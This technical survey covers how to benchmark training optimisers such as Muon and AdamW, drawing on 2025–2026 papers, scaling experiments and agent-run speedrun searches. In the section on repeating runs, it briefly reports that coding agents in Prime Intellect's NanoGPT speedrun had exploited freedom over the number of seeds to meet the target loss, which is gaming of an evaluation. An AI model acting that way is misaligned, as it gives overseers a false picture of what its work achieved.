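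Khona and colleagues used Moonshot's rule, which makes Muon's updates the same average size as AdamW's, instead of tuning the learning rate separately for each optimiser. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule wrong when the model width changes, so the results may understate how well Muon can perform. Muon's advantage was clearest with very large batches. It stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW became unstable and used data less efficiently.

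Developers had already begun to use Muon for their main models. In September 2025, Wen and colleagues wrote that AdamW was still in use, with Kimi K2 as the notable exception. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike. DeepSeek switched from AdamW to Muon for DeepSeek-V4, and its model card gives faster convergence and better stability as the reasons. According to *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report*, the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens.

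These runs show that Muon works at the largest scale, but measuring how much compute it saves would require training the same model again with AdamW. DeepSeek kept AdamW for the parameters outside the hidden matrices, as is usual with Muon (*DeepSeek V4 Arch Train*, 2026). Khona and colleagues switched back to AdamW for the convolution weights in their models' Mamba layers because this improved training.

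### Lower loss but worse fine-tuning

Developers almost always train a language model further on narrower data after pretraining, and the optimiser with the lower pretraining loss may not give the better final model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained nearly 600 models of 30 to 600 million parameters and fine-tuned them in about 29,000 runs. They measured how well each model learned the new task and how much its loss on the original data rose.

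Muon always had the lower pretraining loss. With little pretraining data, it also had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. With more data, AdamW overtook it on this trade-off, and did so earlier on larger models. When the new task was answering mathematical questions, AdamW moved ahead at 320 tokens per parameter on the smallest model but at only 10 on the largest, which is half the compute-optimal amount. Whether this trend continues beyond 600 million parameters is unknown, but these results are a reason not to judge an optimiser by pretraining loss alone.

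To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues looked at the gap between the correct next token's score and the average wrong score, relative to the spread of the wrong scores. Fine-tuning changes all the scores, and a larger ratio makes it less likely that a wrong token outscores the correct one. As pretraining data grew, AdamW's ratio overtook Muon's.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a convex problem. A single matrix W has to store N facts, each matching a random input vector uᵢ with its own output vector vᵢ, and vⱼᵀWuᵢ is the score for answer j given input i. The scores are linear in W, so the cross-entropy loss is convex. They proved that, after one step from W = 0, gradient descent has a higher ratio than Muon if there are enough facts per dimension. As that number grows, gradient descent's advantage approaches a factor of 3π/8, or about 1.18. In simulations, the trend continued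 over many steps. A convex problem can therefore reproduce a change of ranking that does not show up in pretraining loss, although they designed this one to explain a result they already had.

### Why a small network can mislead

A small transformer resembles a large one much more than logistic regression does. Its features change during training, it has the same types of layer, and it can learn from the same text. But the ranking of optimisers depends on batch size, context length and length of training, and all three often differ between the small run and the large one. The mismatch with the large run is even greater for a convex benchmark.

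*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these conditions matter. It first compares 24 optimisers on models of 60 million to one billion parameters, with a context of 256 tokens and no weight decay or gradient clipping. It then tests twelve of them with a context of 32,000 tokens, different text, and both weight decay and clipping. The table gives rank correlations calculated from the paper's perplexities for ordinary transformers.

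| Models compared | Optimisers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million and 1 billion parameters, both with short contexts | 22 | 0.55 |
| 340 million and 1 billion parameters, both with long contexts | 12 | 0.84 |
| 1 billion parameters, short and long contexts | 12 | −0.10 |

The optimiser ranking on a model a third of the size was a good guide when the other conditions stayed the same, but when they changed, even the ranking on a model of the same size was useless.

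Of the twelve optimisers, APOLLO, which saves memory by compressing the information that Adam keeps about past gradients, had the lowest perplexity on the largest model with short contexts and the highest with long ones. In a test that lengthened the context but kept the same text and architecture, APOLLO's perplexity rose from 13.5 to 35.4, and AdamW's from 14.5 to 21.9. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that long contexts produce more complex gradients, which lose more information in compression. Muon also fell behind AdamW in this test, as its perplexity rose from 13.7 to 22.5. SOAP was the most reliable with long contexts, coming first in seven of eight combinations of architecture and size. But at one billion parameters, its own calculations took about 1.4 seconds per step, compared with 0.4 for Muon and 0.02 for AdamW.

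Batch size differs even more between small tests and production. Trinity Large trained with batches of up to 134 million tokens, 1,024 times as large as those Qiu and colleagues used. Qiu and colleagues expect their speed-up of 1.4 to be a lower bound because matrix-preconditioned optimisers gain from larger batches. A small test can therefore underestimate an optimiser's speed-up as well as overestimate it.

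The best settings also depend on the network's shape. When Wen, Dang and colleagues increased the depth of a narrow network from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about three for AdamW and four for Muon. Someone who compares optimisers using settings from a small model is therefore partly comparing how well those settings transfer.

Some failures are easy to miss on a small model. To save time, the standard version of SOAP updates its coordinates only every few steps and leaves out the newest gradient. When Khona and colleagues trained a 621-million-parameter model this way with large batches, the loss spiked early and then settled. On an eight-billion-parameter model, the same fault made training diverge. Updating the coordinates at every step with the newest gradient fixed the problem, and SOAP then performed about as well as Muon.

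## How to test an optimiser on realistic losses

Comparisons of optimisers often disagree because they measure different resources. An optimiser that needs fewer tokens can still take longer to train a model, and one that needs a hundred trial runs to tune is of little use to someone who can run only five. Anyone planning a test should therefore first decide which resource matters to them.

### Six measures of efficiency

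| Measure | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | updates of the parameters | batch size and time per step |
| Tokens or examples | data the model trains on | the optimiser's own calculations |
| Arithmetic operations | all calculations, including the optimiser's | time spent moving data |
| Wall-clock time | hours on fixed hardware | how the result would change with other hardware or code |
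| Memory | values the optimiser stores | speed |
| Tuning cost | trial runs needed to find good settings | how good the best settings are |

Two runs that differ only in batch size can rank in opposite orders on the first two measures. By the earlier formula for gradient noise, a batch equal to the noise scale achieves 50% of the best possible decrease in loss per step, and a batch four times larger achieves 80%. The larger batch therefore takes 37.5% fewer steps but uses 2.5 times as many tokens.

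An optimiser's memory use can matter more than its progress per token. AdamW stores two extra values per parameter, while Muon stores only one for each parameter in the matrices it updates. Xu (2026) points out in *Survey of Optimizers* that a low-memory optimiser that only matches Adam per token may still clearly outperform it, because the memory it saves leaves room for a batch four times larger.

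In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) ranked Muon and AdamW by how much data, time and tuning they needed. They trained two small language models and two vision transformers. Both transformers were trained on CIFAR-100, but one used a version in which the rarest class had about a hundredth as many images as the most common. The table compares validation loss averaged over the whole run, so it also reflects early progress.

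| Workload | Better with equal data | Better with equal time | Muon's training speed relative to AdamW's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million parameters | Muon by 3.3% | AdamW by 7.0% | 38% |
| Language, 33.6 million parameters | Muon by 4.5% | AdamW by 3.4% | 47% |
| Images, balanced classes | Muon by 17.0% | Muon by 19.7% | 34% |
| Images, many rare classes | Muon by 22.4% | Muon by 22.3% | 41% |

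Muon's updates took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW. On images, Muon's advantage per example made up for the extra time, but on text it did not.

Muon's time penalty is much smaller on large models. On models with 4.7 billion parameters, lucaslingle found that a Muon step took about 16% longer than an AdamW step. Akhtar and colleagues, by contrast, used a single GPU, a basic implementation of Muon and only 4,096 tokens per update. Their small language models also trained on only about 20 million tokens, roughly one per parameter.

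The tuning results favoured AdamW. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimiser. A combination picked at random gave an average loss 13.7% above the best for Muon and 7.5% above the best for AdamW. With ten random tries, the expected gap was only 0.7% for Muon and 0.1% for AdamW.

### From a lower loss to a speed-up

Papers on new optimisers often report a lower loss after the same number of steps. To convert this into a speed-up, one has to know how quickly the baseline's loss is falling. Suppose the baseline's excess loss, the part above the lowest achievable loss, falls as T^(−0.3), where T is the number of steps. If a new method has 3% lower excess loss after T steps, the baseline needs sT steps to catch up, where

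s^(−0.3) = 0.97, so s = 0.97^(−1/0.3) ≈ 1.107.

The speed-up is about 1.107 in steps. If each step of the new method takes 10% longer, the speed-up in time is 1.107/1.10, or about 1.006. On a run of 30 days, that saves about four and a half hours.

The speed-up depends heavily on the exponent. The same 3% reduction in excess loss corresponds to a speed-up of 1.36 if the exponent is 0.1, but only 1.06 if it is 0.5. The speed-up also depends on the lowest achievable loss, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose the baseline ends at 3.00 and the new method at 2.97. If the lowest achievable loss is 2.0, the excess is 3% lower and the speed-up is 1.11. If it is 2.5, the excess is 6% lower and, with the same exponent, the speed-up is 1.23.

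It is safer to measure the speed-up directly, by training the baseline for more steps (for example, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 times as many) and checking which run matches the new method. Each baseline run needs its own complete learning-rate schedule.

Tuning a new optimiser takes a one-off amount of extra compute. If the optimiser uses 5% less compute per full run, but tuning it takes 20 extra trials that each use 2% of the compute of a full run, it saves compute overall only after eight full runs.

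### Workloads and a finish line

The first step is to choose workloads that resemble the intended use in data, architecture, batch size and length of training. Choosing them before seeing any results stops the tester from keeping only the networks that suit the new method. It is a warning sign if the winner changes when a few workloads are left out, as happened in the first AlgoPerf competition.

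The next step is to fix either a training budget or a target loss. Loss curves often cross, so someone who chooses the stopping point afterwards can also choose the winner. Plotting the best result so far does not solve this, because those curves can cross too. *Lecture 10 Cheat Sheet*, from a course on optimisation, includes an example in which they cross several times.

A test can measure either the time an optimiser takes to reach a fixed target or its final loss after a fixed budget. Either result can depend on a target or budget that happens to suit one method. If so, the ranking changes when the target or budget changes slightly, as Muon's did when AlgoPerf's targets became about 10% easier. Reporting results for several targets, all chosen in advance, reveals this dependence.

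### Counting the cost of tuning

Each optimiser needs its own search space, because a good learning rate or weight decay for one can be bad for another. Each also needs the same tuning budget, so that a carefully tuned new method isn't compared with a poorly tuned baseline. It is a sign of poor tuning if the best setting is at the edge of the range searched, or if the baseline keeps improving with more trials. Akhtar and colleagues widened their ranges after a first search, and the best learning rates for Muon and AdamW then fell inside the wider ranges.

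Even when two optimisers get equal tuning budgets, which one does better can depend on the size of the budget. Suppose 5% of optimiser A's settings give a loss of 2.9 and the rest give 3.3, while half of optimiser B's settings give 3.0 and the rest give 3.1. The table shows the expected loss of the best setting found by random search.

| Settings tried | Optimiser A | Optimiser B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 | 3.05 |
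| 5 | 3.21 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 3.14 | 3.00 |
| 30 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 3.00 |

A has the better best setting, but B is the better choice for anyone who can try fewer than 28.

Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues proposed measuring this curve in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*. They define an optimiser as an update rule plus a probability distribution for drawing its settings. The usual advice to start Adam with a learning rate near 0.001 is then part of the optimiser. They train a network with many random settings, repeatedly draw small samples from the results, and average the best result in each sample. One set of runs then gives the expected result for every smaller budget.

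On nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result for every number of tuning trials tested. Versions of SGD were about 20% worse on average with few trials and 10% worse with many. Tuning all of Adam's settings did worse than tuning the learning rate alone with few trials, but came within 2% or 3% of it as the number of trials grew.

These results are limited because Sivaprasad and colleagues derived the distributions partly from the tasks on which they then compared the optimisers, and did not count the work this took. They also tested no transformers, so their results are weak evidence about language models. But the method still works for newer optimisers. Kasimbeg and colleagues drew similar curves for AlgoPerf and found that DiLoCo had the best expected result with up to five tries, while NAdamW and Muon did better with more.

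Even with an equal number of trials, a comparison is not quite fair if one optimiser has seven settings to tune and another has three. Publishing the search ranges and the full curve of best result against number of trials lets readers compare the optimisers at the number of trials they can run.

### Finishing and repeating runs

Optimisers should be compared only after each has completed its learning-rate schedule. Otherwise, the comparison favours methods that do well at a high learning rate, even if others gain more when it falls. Wen and colleagues observed loss curves crossing during the decay, so a ranking made before the decay ends can be wrong. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes coding agents that searched for better optimisers, and one of the agents sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had come down.

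To save money, testers often tune on shorter runs. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives every optimiser 100 trials on two datasets and 50 on two others, all at 20% of the full run length, then retrains the best setting at full length with three random seeds. This is sensible, but the best learning rate usually falls as runs get longer. Under the 1/√T rule from convex theory, a rate tuned at a fifth of the length would be about 2.2 times too high for the full run. The search also stops weak trials early, which can disadvantage settings that start slowly.

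Repeating runs with new seeds, which change the initial weights or the order of the data, shows how much the results vary by chance. Without repeats, an optimiser can look better by chance and then do worse than its rival when someone runs the test again.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a rule that the company Prime Intellect later set for coding agents competing in the NanoGPT speedrun. To show that a recipe reached the target loss of 3.28, an agent had to train it with eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe that did not truly reach the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. Fixing the number of seeds also mattered because earlier agents had exploited the freedom to choose it.

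The rule implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between seeds. At that noise level, you need about 14 runs of each recipe to detect a true difference of 0.001 between two recipes at two standard errors. Trying many variants makes the problem worse. If someone tests 100 useless changes once each, the luckiest will look about 0.003 better than average. The winner of a search therefore needs runs that weren't used to choose it.

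Using the same seeds for both recipes can reduce the noise, because some of the random variation then affects both equally. Prime Intellect found that several agents worked this out for themselves by rerunning one recipe with the same seed and seeing that the loss varied much less than it did between seeds. They then redesigned their screening tests around this.

### New conditions and unseen workloads

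After finding a winner under one set of conditions, the tester should vary batch size, training length and model size to check whether the result holds more generally. The tester should mainly look for a steady trend in the winner's lead. A 1.4× speed-up that shrinks each time the model doubles in size is poor evidence for using the optimiser on a much larger model, unless the tester can trace the trend to bad settings.

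Three values for each of the three conditions give 27 combinations. Changing one condition at a time from a central case needs only seven, but it misses interactions, such as an optimiser that gains from large batches only in long runs. Adding the combination closest to the intended use covers the most important interaction.

The last step is to test the chosen method on workloads that played no part in its design. People who develop an optimiser on eight networks gradually adapt it to those eight, even if they tune fairly on each. If this has happened, its lead over other optimisers shrinks or disappears on a ninth. Akhtar and colleagues fixed all their settings and analyses before using the official test data, which protects against overfitting to the validation data. Protecting against an unrepresentative choice of networks still requires testing on new networks or tasks.

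### When a cheap proxy is good enough

Few people can run this whole procedure on the model they care about, so they use a proxy, a substitute problem that needs less compute. A proxy is justified if optimisers rank in the same order on it as on the target problem. The tester checks this by running several known optimisers on both problems and comparing the results.

Rank correlation is one measure of agreement between a proxy and its target. Another is decision accuracy, the share of pairs that both put in the same order, which *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses for choosing training data. No proxy could predict the order of a pair whose difference on the target is too small to distinguish from noise. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) leaves such differences out when it calculates rank correlation.

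A high correlation is weak evidence when it comes from only a few comparisons. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between results on models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The correlation covers five combinations of settings, and one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order. A random order would do at least this well once in 24 attempts on average. There was also a predictable failure, in which some high learning rates that worked well on the small model made the large model overfit.

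A proxy's settings matter as well as its size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), small models trained at standard learning rates produced dataset rankings that had a correlation below 0.75 with those of larger models, and very low learning rates made the rankings more reliable. Such low rates would probably make a proxy worse for comparing optimisers, because many differences between optimisers depend on large steps near the limit of stability.

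Even a fairly accurate proxy produces many false winners if most new optimisers are no better than the baseline. Suppose one new optimiser in ten beats the baseline on the target, and the proxy is right 75% of the time for good and bad optimisers alike. Out of 1,000 optimisers, it passes 75 of the 100 good ones and 225 of the 900 bad ones, so three quarters of those that pass would fail to beat the baseline on the target. If the proxy were right 90% of the time, half of those that pass would still fail.

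Such a proxy is still useful for screening, since running the larger test on 300 candidates takes less compute than running it on 1,000, but it is not good enough for the final choice. Its accuracy may also fall for a new kind of optimiser. For example, a problem that ranks Adam, Lion and SGD correctly may not rank Muon correctly if the problem's parameters do not form matrices.

### What convex tests are still good for

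Convex problems are good for finding bugs, because theory often gives the exact answer. On a parabola with curvature h, gradient descent with momentum 0.9 should be stable for every step size below 3.8/h and diverge above it, so code that diverges at 1/h has a mistake. The test takes less than a second, and it can catch a mistake that could look like an ordinary bad result in a large training run.

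Prime Intellect reports that an agent using the language model Kimi K3 wrote its own version of SOAP, which did very badly in the speedrun, with a loss of 4.79. The agent then tried the code on a quadratic with noisy gradients. After 400 steps, the agent's version still had 79% of its initial error, compared with 0.8% for SGD, and its updates were almost at right angles to the gradient.

The bug was that when SOAP updated its coordinates, the agent's code rotated the running average of squared gradients into the new coordinates. Rotating squared gradients does not give the same result as squaring rotated gradients, and can produce negative numbers. Rebuilding the average after each change fixed the problem on the quadratic and lowered the speedrun loss to 3.57, but the agent dropped SOAP because Muon's loss was about 3.31. The quadratic was enough to reveal the bug, but the agent had to train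 the network to learn whether the corrected method was competitive.

Another simulation was more misleading because it measured how accurately the code did its intended calculation, and greater accuracy did not help training. Muon's approximation is meant to bring the singular values of its update close to one, and in this test they ranged from 0.68 to 1.13. A Kimi K3 agent found coefficients that brought them all to between 0.999 and 1.001. With those coefficients, the loss in the speedrun was 3.2890 instead of 3.2868, which is no improvement and may be slightly worse.

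Convex problems can also reveal when an optimiser diverges and isolate a single mechanism. For instance, the quadratics with similar blocks and those with different blocks differed only in how their curvatures were grouped. Changing a network's architecture to alter that grouping would change many other things too.

A better synthetic problem for comparing optimisers should have several properties that standard convex benchmarks usually lack:

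- a wide range of curvatures, for example falling roughly as 1/i, and realistic class frequencies;
- gradient noise that depends on the direction and shrinks with larger batches;
- parameters arranged in matrices, with coordinates that have a meaning, so that Adam and Muon can behave as they do in a network;
- curvature that depends on the parameters, which a small two-layer model can provide without being convex;
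- a known lowest loss, so that speed-ups do not depend on a fitted value.

Before relying on such a test problem, its designer should check that it reproduces known results on neural networks, including a case where the ranking of optimisers changes. At least some of these results should be ones the designer did not use to build the problem.

### Automated searches for optimisers

A program can search for new optimisers by generating update rules, training small models with them and keeping the best. The sign-based optimiser Lion is the best-known product of this approach. The results depend heavily on the small training tasks, because the search can find rules that exploit any difference between those tasks and real training. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) notes that whether the rules transfer to the real problem depends on how well the search tasks match its gradient statistics, scale and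 hardware limits.

Lion did well in some of the comparisons described earlier, but came eleventh of thirteen in the self-tuning results that Kasimbeg and colleagues published in 2026.

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) evolves update rules from combinations of simple operations, scores them by how well they train models on various tasks, and reports improvements over Adam on vision benchmarks. *CliffSearch* (2026) keeps the transformer fixed and evolves only the update rule, starting from Muon, Adam and AdamW. One version of its search still selected the original Adam as the best optimiser overall. In another run, one improvement came from fixing a bug in an earlier candidate.

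In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the optimiser they discovered on a larger model than those used in the search. Four language-model agents ran the search. One proposed ideas, another wrote them as short programs in a special language, a third compiled the programs and used them to train models, and the last reviewed the results. The compiler rejected invalid rules before they used any training time. The search used transformers with 50, 96, 201 and 514 million parameters and gave most weight to the largest.

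The resulting optimiser, RS-MR, modifies Muon by rescaling the rows of the momentum matrix before the usual orthogonalisation. It then shrinks the update in blocks where it agrees poorly with the current gradient, or where momentum and gradient have often disagreed. Li and colleagues chose RS-MR based on its result after 3,000 steps on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The table shows the validation loss in bits per byte of text.

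| Optimiser | Loss |
|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.7984 |
| Tenth-best discovered optimiser | 0.8015 |
| Muon | 0.8029 |
| AdamW | 0.8984 |
| Lion | 0.9201 |
| SGD with momentum | 1.1494 |

The result transferred to a model about twice as large as the largest in the search. RS-MR was ahead of Muon at every check during training, and the tenth-best discovery also beat Muon, so the lead is unlikely to come only from selecting a result that was best by chance. But the top five discoveries are within 0.00007 of each other, so their order is probably due to chance.

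The size of RS-MR's improvement over a well-tuned Muon is much less certain. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, training times or separate tuning of the baselines. RS-MR's extra factors make its steps smaller than Muon's at the same learning rate, so lowering Muon's learning rate might give it some of the same gain. The 11% gap between AdamW and Muon is another reason for caution, because it corresponds to a ninefold speed-up if loss falls with compute at the exponent of 0.05 mentioned earlier. The comparison by Wen and colleagues found a speed-up of at most 1.4 times. Nine is probably too high because loss falls faster early in training, but AdamW was probably also poorly tuned.

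The run was also short, at 3.15 billion tokens, or about three per parameter. A 0.57% lead in such a run is worth following up with a longer run and a separate search for Muon's settings.

The agents in Prime Intellect's first experiment searched directly on the speedrun's 124-million-parameter model. They made about 10,000 runs and cut the number of steps to 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. They were good at combining and tuning known methods but struggled to produce new ones. They did not always retune the learning rate before testing a new optimiser, and may have dropped good ideas such as Shampoo and SOAP for that reason. They also tended to keep adding components. Removing some and readjusting the remaining settings improved the record by about 20 steps.

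In the second experiment, published in August 2026, agents had no internet access and started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, cut this to 2,726 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Again, none of the 153 agent runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect did not test these recipes on larger models and is unsure whether they would scale.

Andrej Karpathy tested his agent's changes on a larger model. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. Together, these changes also made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the improvements carried over from 12 to 24 layers, but they included changes to the architecture and initial weights as well as to AdamW's settings. This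 is encouraging evidence that small experiments can improve a training recipe, but it does not isolate the optimiser's effect or compare it with another optimiser.

### What a credible test costs

Akhtar and colleagues needed only one GPU for their small models. The comparison in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* took about 1,400 GPU-hours, including tuning. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $2,800, which many university groups can afford.

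Testing across many networks costs more. The base time limits of AlgoPerf's nine workloads add up to about 74 hours on four GPUs, or 295 GPU-hours for one setting. Trying 100 settings on all nine could take up to 29,500 GPU-hours per optimiser, or $59,000 at the same price of $2 per GPU-hour. Google granted computing time for the latest results. Prime Intellect's first search used about 14,000 GPU-hours on more powerful chips that would otherwise have been idle.

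Model size soon becomes the main factor in how much compute a test needs. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute to train. A hundred trials on a model with 100 million parameters then use as much compute as one run with a billion parameters, or a hundredth of the compute for one run with ten billion.

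The value of the larger test depends on how much training it will affect. For a company planning a $50 million run, an optimiser that made training 1.05 times faster would save about $2.4 million. A $1 million test would, on average, pay for itself on that run if it had at least a 42% chance of finding such an optimiser. A research group that trains a few small models would do better to use its trials to tune AdamW's learning rate, and to rely on larger groups' results to choose one or two other optimisers to test. Those results are much more useful if they include the settings and full loss curve of every run, because other researchers can then work out the speed-up for their own budget and target.
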